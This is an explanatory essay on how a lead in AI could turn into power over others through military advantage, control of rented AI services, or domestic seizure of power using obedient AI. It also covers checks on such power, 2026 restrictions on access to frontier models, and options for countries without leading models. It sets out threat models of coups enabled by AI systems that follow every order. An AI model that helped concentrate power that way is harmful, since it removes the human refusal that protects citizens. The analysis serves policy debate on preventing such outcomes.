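Military superiority is the most direct route to power over others. Better AI could find weaknesses in an enemy's computers, coordinate large numbers of drones and speed up weapons research. But a lead in software doesn't immediately become a military lead, because someone still has to build and test the equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that abundant AI labour will speed up mathematics and computer science far more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A leader would therefore have to keep its software advantage long enough to turn it into weapons, or find a form of attack that needs little new equipment, such as hacking.

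A country with much better drones might win every conventional battle and still be unable to occupy a nuclear-armed rival. It could gain control only if it could disable the rival's nuclear weapons, intercept nearly all of them or persuade the rival's government to surrender. Any attempt would be extremely dangerous, even if it were likely to succeed, because failure could kill millions of people.

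A leader could also gain power by controlling what others need. If a country runs its hospitals, factories and government offices on AI rented from the leader, it may become much richer while the leader gains the ability to threaten it. How much the leader can demand depends on the country's next-best alternative. If access to the leader's model is worth $100 billion a year to the country and a free open-weight model would provide $90 billion of that, the country should give up no more than $10 billion a year to keep access. If the free model would provide only $20 billion, the leader could demand up to $80 billion. Open-weight models therefore limit the leader's power even over countries that never use them. Chip suppliers have similar leverage, but chips keep working after delivery, whereas a supplier can cut off a rented model in a day.

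The third route to power is within the leader's own country. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and legislators got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

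The contest function shows how much such reluctance can matter. Suppose a president commands forces worth 100, the opponents of a coup have 60, and m is 2.

| What the president's forces do | President's strength | Opponents' strength | President's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obey | 100 | 60 | 74% |
| Half refuse to take part | 50 | 60 | 41% |
| Half join the opposition | 50 | 110 | 17% |

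If AI systems could do soldiers' work and obeyed every order, a president would not need soldiers who were willing to carry out those orders. Such systems could also replace officials who might leak a plan and workers who might strike. Taking power this way does not require a large lead over other countries. A group could take over a country whose AI was only average if it controlled the systems on which the government and army relied.

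### What could stop a leader

A leader's rivals can combine. Suppose the leader has a strength of 120 and two other countries have 100 each, again with m at 2. In a three-way contest, the leader wins 42% of the time, more than either of the others. If the other two join forces, the leader's chance falls to 26%. Davidson's condition that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else also compares the leader with all the others combined.

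But a coalition needs time to form, and each member may prefer to let others take the risk. A leader can exploit this by offering some of them good access to its AI. Colonial powers often used similar offers to defeat their opponents one at a time. Keohane and Martin suggest that institutions can help potential partners trust each other by publishing information about military spending and about who gains from an agreement. Members of an AI coalition might similarly report how many advanced chips they own.

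Suppliers of scarce inputs, such as ASML, which builds chip-making machines, can also resist. But in Sytsma's simulations, even strong restrictions on chips and research usually failed if the leader's AI was improving itself.

Within a country, courts, elections and legislatures limit what a company or president can do with AI. Their main weakness is that they are slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of technological change happening in a decade. A four-year presidential term would then contain 40 years of change. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

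Laws also need people or machines to enforce them. A court order does little to restrain a ruler whose automated police ignore it, so a legislature should restrict such systems before the government depends on them. It could, for example, require military AI to refuse illegal orders and let more than one branch of government inspect it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power may be feasible only before AI starts to change the world rapidly. Once that change is under way, a group that expects to win has less reason to sign such an agreement.

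### Who had access to the strongest models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

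Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

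The government's reasons are not entirely clear. An 80,000 Hours interviewer, speaking with Anton Leicht, cited a Wired report that the decision was partly a response to Anthropic giving the South Korean company SK Telecom access to Mythos. The administration had alleged that SK Telecom had ties to China.

These events count against the idea that a company could use a lead in AI to dominate the world without interference. One of the leading developers could not sell its best models for 19 days because a government department objected. The government's power is a check on the company, but it also gives a few officials more control. This check should do little to reassure someone who fears a coup by a president, since the president's administration can decide who uses the strongest models.

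The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has repeatedly changed which chips the rules cover. The aim is a relative gain, but the controls reduce American chipmakers' sales and give Chinese firms a stronger reason to develop their own chips. Enforcement is difficult, as it was when Britain tried to stop exports of textile machinery. According to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, from PBS News, Huang told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. The controls still have some effect, since a buyer who has to smuggle chips probably gets fewer of them and pays more.

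### Whether wide access makes the world safer

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This would share the absolute gains widely. It would also make it harder for one group to dominate, because rivals could use similar AI to defend themselves, and customers could turn to another supplier.

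The main objection is that some dangers depend on what a model can do, not on who is ahead. A criminal group can shut down a hospital with any AI good enough to get past the hospital's defences, even if the American government has better AI. Wide access helps the hospital too, but attackers can use a new model at once, whereas the hospital may take months to repair its software. A limited release such as Project Glasswing gives some defenders a head start, but open-weight models tend to catch up within months.

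Open-weight releases are especially hard to control because a developer cannot take them back or see how people use them. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if free models stayed four months behind the best ones, the United States would have only four months to prepare defences against each dangerous new capability. American developers would also have only four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

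A second objection is that the leading developer could use its lead to slow down, test its models more carefully and solve safety problems before going further, as some people want it to. The time it has to do this depends on how quickly followers catch up. If everyone has the same methods and computing power, a developer that pauses may fall behind.

A lead long enough for careful safety work may also be long enough to prepare an attack or a seizure of power. Other countries cannot easily tell which the leader is doing, and the leader may change its mind. The case for protecting a lead is therefore much stronger if outsiders can inspect the leader's work and the leader has made commitments that are hard to break. It is also stronger if AI is more useful for attack than for defence, because wide access would then put more people in danger.

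The two sides can agree on some kinds of access. A developer can sell access to a model while keeping its weights private, refusing dangerous requests and watching for abuse. Customers then get most of the absolute gains, but the developer or its government can still cut them off, so selling access shares wealth more than power. Countries that want a more secure position need something to offer in return, or a model of their own.

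### What countries without leading models can do

Leicht expects most countries outside the United States and China to bear many of AI's risks while receiving few of its benefits, unless they find something the leaders need. Europe, Japan and South Korea already control some important stages of the chip supply chain. They could also offer factories for AI-designed products, facilities for testing new medicines and data from established industries. If an AI proposes a cure for cancer, for example, someone still has to test and manufacture it.

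Leicht's main proposal is "compute for access". A country would help an American developer build data centres, and in return the developer would promise the country's businesses the same access to new models as American businesses get. The country would need to move quickly, because a large data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build. Leicht suggests that offering a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could be enough to win such a promise.

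He thinks these deals would be more reliable with companies than with the American government, which might use a technology agreement as leverage in an unrelated dispute. As an example, he cites the United States bringing food safety standards into negotiations over a technology deal with Britain. A developer with data centres abroad would have its own reason to lobby against restrictions on the countries that host them.

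Equal access is meant to guard against the United States letting its own firms use a model while denying it to foreign firms. It would not have protected anyone from the June withdrawal, because American customers lost Fable 5 too. Access to a restricted programme such as Glasswing would be harder to obtain. Leicht expects that participating firms would have to meet American security standards and convince the government that they have no close ties to China.

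A group of countries could instead build their own leading model. Leicht puts the cost at around $500 billion over four years. For a coalition of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, that would be roughly 0.4% of combined GDP a year, so they could afford it. They would still have to find customers for the model, withstand American pressure to stop, and agree on how to share the cost and control. Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would currently pay its share.

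A cheaper project that aimed to stay a few months behind would provide some protection if a supplier cut off access. But if its developers relied on studying or copying the best models, they might lose their source of ideas when those models became secret. Such a project would also do little for countries that mainly fear that a lead of 4 to 12 months will keep growing. Leicht argues that these countries would need a model at the frontier.
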